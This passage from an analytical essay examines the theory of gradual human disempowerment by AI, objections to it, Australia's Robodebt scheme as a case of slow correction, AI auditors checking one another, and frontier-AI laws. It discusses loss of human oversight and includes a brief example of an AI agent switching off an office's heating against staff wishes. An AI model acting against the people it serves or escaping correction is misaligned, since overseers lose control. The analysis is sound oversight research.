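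### How the losses could reinforce each other

Competition pushes companies and states to give AI more work and check it less. A firm whose managers check every AI decision may lose business to one whose managers don't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. Expectations add to this pressure. If students think AI will soon do accountancy, fewer will train as accountants, which will give firms more reason to use AI.

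The economy, the state and culture can also weaken one another. Companies can spend some of their profits from AI on lobbying and advertising, and so get laws and attitudes that let them use more AI. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the tobacco industry, which used its wealth for decades to influence policy and public opinion.

Some remedies may only move the problem to the state. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, people can still buy food, but they rely on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues think state control of AI-made culture carries a similar risk, because it would give officials more power over what voters believe.

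Ordinary statistics might give little warning. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI takes over some tasks and collapse shortly before it takes over the last ones. GDP could keep growing throughout. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want statisticians to measure AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, and to track how many major corporate decisions AI makes. They acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

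### Objections

Tom Davidson disputes the economic step of the gradual disempowerment argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes. He argues that if wages disappear, income goes to the people who own capital. They can have AI invest for them, and governments can tax whatever AI systems earn. This is a good reply to the claim that everyone would become poor or powerless, but it helps people without capital much less, and it assumes that the state will go on protecting property and collecting taxes for their benefit. Without wages to fall back on, people who lose their investments or state payments have no way to recover.

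Davidson thinks extreme concentration of power is more likely than the disempowerment of all humans. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would keep their formal authority, could ask truthful AI advisers what was coming, and would be few enough to make a deal. If developers align AI with human intentions, he guesses the disempowerment of all humans is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

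Rulers can keep formal authority after losing real power, though. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the King's name, but he has no say in how the government spends it. British kings lost their power partly through civil war and revolution, however, so their history is weak evidence that rulers would lose power without noticing. Whether rulers would keep control also matters less to most people than it may seem, because a state that answers only to a few dozen people is unanswerable to everyone else.

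He also argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good for people, since human officials are often selfish or incompetent. People can hand over decisions and still steer as long as they can correct mistakes, and gradual disempowerment is a danger mainly when they lose that ability.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this one include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the decline. People form movements, take sides and fight back. They also act on what they expect, as when customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. Fear of advanced AI could therefore cause a political upheaval before the technology arrives, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

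Davidson is right that a forecast without organised opposition is incomplete. But opposition doesn't always succeed, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance and automated security forces to make protest less effective. If so, how early people resist matters a great deal. Davidson is optimistic about this too, because he expects a gradual problem to give people time to understand it and respond. Whether they do depends partly on how quickly institutions correct a mistake that people can already see.

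### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a good case for studying this, because the mistake was simple and several official investigations have published the details. It used no advanced AI. From about July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services used an automated process to find people who had supposedly received too much in benefits. The judge who approved the latest settlement, Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, describes how it worked:

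1. The department obtained a person's income from the tax office and spread it evenly over the fortnights of the period.
2. It compared this average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight.
3. If the average was higher, it asked the person to explain the difference.
4. If the person didn't explain it adequately, the department declared a debt and began to collect it.

The law based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight, so averaging could produce a debt from honest reports. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and then loses her job. For the next 13 fortnights she truthfully reports no income and receives A$500 a fortnight in benefits. Averaging her A$26,000 over the whole year makes it appear that she earned A$1,000 every fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified rule), she appears to have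 been entitled to only A$50 a fortnight while unemployed. The department therefore demands A$450 for each of those 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total, although she owes nothing.

Averaging works only for people with steady earnings, which many people on benefits don't have. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* adds that it works especially badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't line up. The woman in the example could clear herself with payslips, but the scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so some people had to find records several years old.

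The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each on average. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly by taking money from their benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, called this "a massive failure of public administration". Beach notes many documented cases of deaths connected to the debts.

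### Who stopped it, and why it took so long

Several people and institutions had a chance to stop the scheme.

| Date | Who checked or objected | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services | The proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging, and Cabinet approved it |
| End of 2016 | Press and public | The department paused the scheme in January 2017 to improve it |
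| April 2017 | The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government | He found the scheme lawful, and it resumed |
| From 2017 | The tribunal that hears benefit appeals | It rejected averaging in individual cases, and the department carried on |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer | He advised that aspects of averaging broke the law |
| November 2019 | The Federal Court, in a case brought by Deanna Amato | The government conceded and stopped relying on averaging alone |

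The early checks failed partly because officials controlled what the people doing the checking saw. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official intentionally misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal and that another intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four people it investigated, including the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet. Beach quotes an earlier public inquiry that took a harsher view, finding that the minister's failure to ask an obvious question had allowed Cabinet to be misled.

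The tribunal saw the problem clearly but could decide only the cases in front of it. The department neither appealed against the tribunal's 2017 rulings nor followed them. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, an appeal would have made the cases public. By accepting defeat case by case, the department could keep using the same method on everyone else.

Amato's case ended this because the government had to defend the method in open court or give it up. BTW Media notes that the government agreed to the court's orders, so the whole scheme did not go to a contested trial. Other people affected by the scheme had started a class action earlier in November 2019.

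The scheme ran for about 52 months. Complaints were prominent by the end of 2016, so the state could see there was a problem, but the scheme continued for nearly three more years. For most of that time, nobody with the authority to stop it was willing to accept that it was unlawful. The state was able to end it quickly, about two months after the Solicitor-General's advice. On average, the scheme wrongly claimed money from about 8,300 people a month, and a faster program would do more damage over the same three years.

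Compensation has taken much longer. The government agreed to pay A$112 million in 2021. Murphy then saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and he thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy. The public inquiry later released thousands of documents, many of which the claimants had never seen. Those documents led to a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, and the last payments may not arrive until July 2028.

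Robodebt only partly fits the theory of gradual disempowerment. Australia needed its citizens' taxes and votes throughout, but this dependence did not prevent the harm. Ministers had also openly chosen to cut spending on benefits, so the goal was not emergent. But the people affected had unusually little influence. Many were poor or ill, and one minister had promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". If states respond least to the people they need least, a state that needed hardly anyone's labour might treat many more people this way. This extrapolates from one scheme, but it makes the courts more important, because Amato did not need economic power to win in court.

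The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which address failures in this sequence. It recommended that Cabinet proposals include any legal advice on whether the law has to change, that the tribunal's successor publish important first-level rulings, and that department heads have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. It also recommended that the government publish the rules its programs apply and consider giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says the government has since carried out the recommendations on budget proposals and on dealing with the Ombudsman.

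An audit body would make errors easier to see, but the recommendation doesn't give it the power to stop a program. Another recommendation, that the agency should generally not collect a debt while the person is disputing it, comes closer to an automatic stop. If this had applied to Robodebt, a person could have halted collection of their own debt by disputing it, without first persuading a minister that the whole scheme was wrong.

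### AI systems that check one another

Governments may soon use AI to do some of this auditing. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, propose giving AI systems different mandates and having them check each other, much as branches of government do. A labour department's AI might examine a company's hiring program for discrimination, and a court's AI might test whether another agency's risk scores violate constitutional rights. Private companies' systems would also check the government's. Evans and colleagues think regulators have little chance without such systems, and imagine a financial regulator sending business graduates with spreadsheets to catch AI-assisted traders who are colluding in ways no person could follow.

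An AI auditor could recalculate every debt in a benefits system, whereas a tribunal hears only the cases people bring to it. A simple program that compared averaged incomes with a sample of real payslips would probably have exposed the flaw in Australia's Robodebt scheme within weeks.

Evans and colleagues ask who audits the auditors. They answer that no concentration of intelligence, human or artificial, should regulate itself, and that people should hold some of the roles. Their essay is short and has no experiment behind it. Robodebt shows why separate mandates are not enough. The Ombudsman and the tribunal each had one, but the Ombudsman lacked reliable information and the tribunal lacked the power to change the method. An AI auditor would have the same weaknesses if it had only the information a department sent it, or if nobody had to act on its findings.

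AI auditors could also miss the same problems, especially if they run on the same underlying model. A government that wants real checks therefore needs to buy its auditors from different developers and test whether they fail on the same cases.

Someone has to decide what each auditor is for. *Self-governing systems* (2025) examines whether the AI in a hybrid works for the people in it or for outside interests. In one example, an AI agent turns off an office's heating to save energy while the staff want to stay warm. Adding a second agent to argue for comfort would help only if the staff could influence which agent wins. The paper's requirements for such systems include a procedure for changing the rules and a way to appeal penalties.

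The chain of auditors therefore has to end with people who can replace an auditor or change its mandate, such as judges or elected legislators. They would need AI to help them understand much of the evidence, so their oversight would have the same limits as other AI-assisted oversight. But they could still run simple tests, such as planting known violations and counting how many the auditor reports.

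### Keeping people in the feedback

The economist Glen Weyl would start with the design of the system. In a November 2025 talk reported by the Harvard Gazette, he argued that separating digital systems from people makes the systems dangerous, because they lose the feedback that keeps them stable, and less useful, because they are cut off from the people who do the work. He gave the example of Kaizen, the Japanese approach to manufacturing, in which factories gave line workers carefully chosen information about the wider production process and the workers used it to improve their own steps. He also praised Polis, a tool used in Taiwan that groups people's opinions into clusters and shows where the clusters agree.

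Robodebt partly supports him. An employee who looked at the woman's file could have seen that she had lost her job halfway through the year. The Royal Commission recommended consulting frontline staff properly when designing new programs and giving them better ways to report problems.

But the department kept going despite plenty of feedback from the public, the press and the tribunal. Kaizen worked because the workers could change something and their managers wanted them to. Weyl's approach therefore suits organisations that want to find their mistakes. Where managers would rather not know, someone outside the organisation needs the power to make them act.

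### Laws on AI developers

Recent laws give outsiders some of this power over the companies that build the most capable AI models. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes three American state laws. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains that Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained powers to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

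| Law | What it makes visible | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, reports of serious incidents within 15 days, and warnings from protected whistleblowers | Fine the company |
| New York RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours | Fine the company up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar information, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 | Use the audit to check what the company says about itself |
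| EU AI Act | The results of the Commission's own evaluations of a model | Restrict the model's sale, or fine the company up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The state laws leave the most important choices to the company. It writes its own safety framework, including how much risk it will accept and what it will do when a model exceeds that limit. The laws make it harder for the company to abandon the framework quietly. This is useful because employees, journalists and rivals can compare the company's conduct with its promises. But a company with a weak framework can comply by following it, and none of the three laws requires a regulator's approval before a company trains or releases a model.

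The fines are also small relative to these companies' revenue. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be about $1.5 billion, or 3%. Keeping a model off the European market could cost a company even more, and this is the only power in the table that directly stops a company from doing something.

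The EU's authority over AI used inside a company is less certain. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) notes that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers the testing of unreleased models. If they are right, a company could use a powerful model for its own research for months before the Commission could do much about it, and during that time the model could speed up the development of its successors.

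Illinois's audits could examine a company more closely, but they happen only once a year. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026, so an annual auditor might be reviewing safeguards for models the company had already replaced. The audits' value also depends heavily on access. For example, a regulator that could read the unredacted version of METR's report on Anthropic could judge the company much better than the public can.

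None of these laws on developers would have applied to Robodebt, which needed only a tax database and simple division. Other rules have to cover the agencies and companies that use automated systems, and the EU's main rule on human oversight, Article 14, won't apply before December 2027.

All of these laws also need a government willing to enforce them. If AI companies come to provide much of a state's revenue, restricting a model will cost the state money. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* therefore argues that legislatures should tax AI before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. But the tax would make the state more dependent on AI companies, which is the problem of shifted burdens that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The case for acting early is stronger for powers to inspect and stop AI systems. Governments still get most of their money from people's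 work and spending, so they can probably pass such laws more easily now than later.
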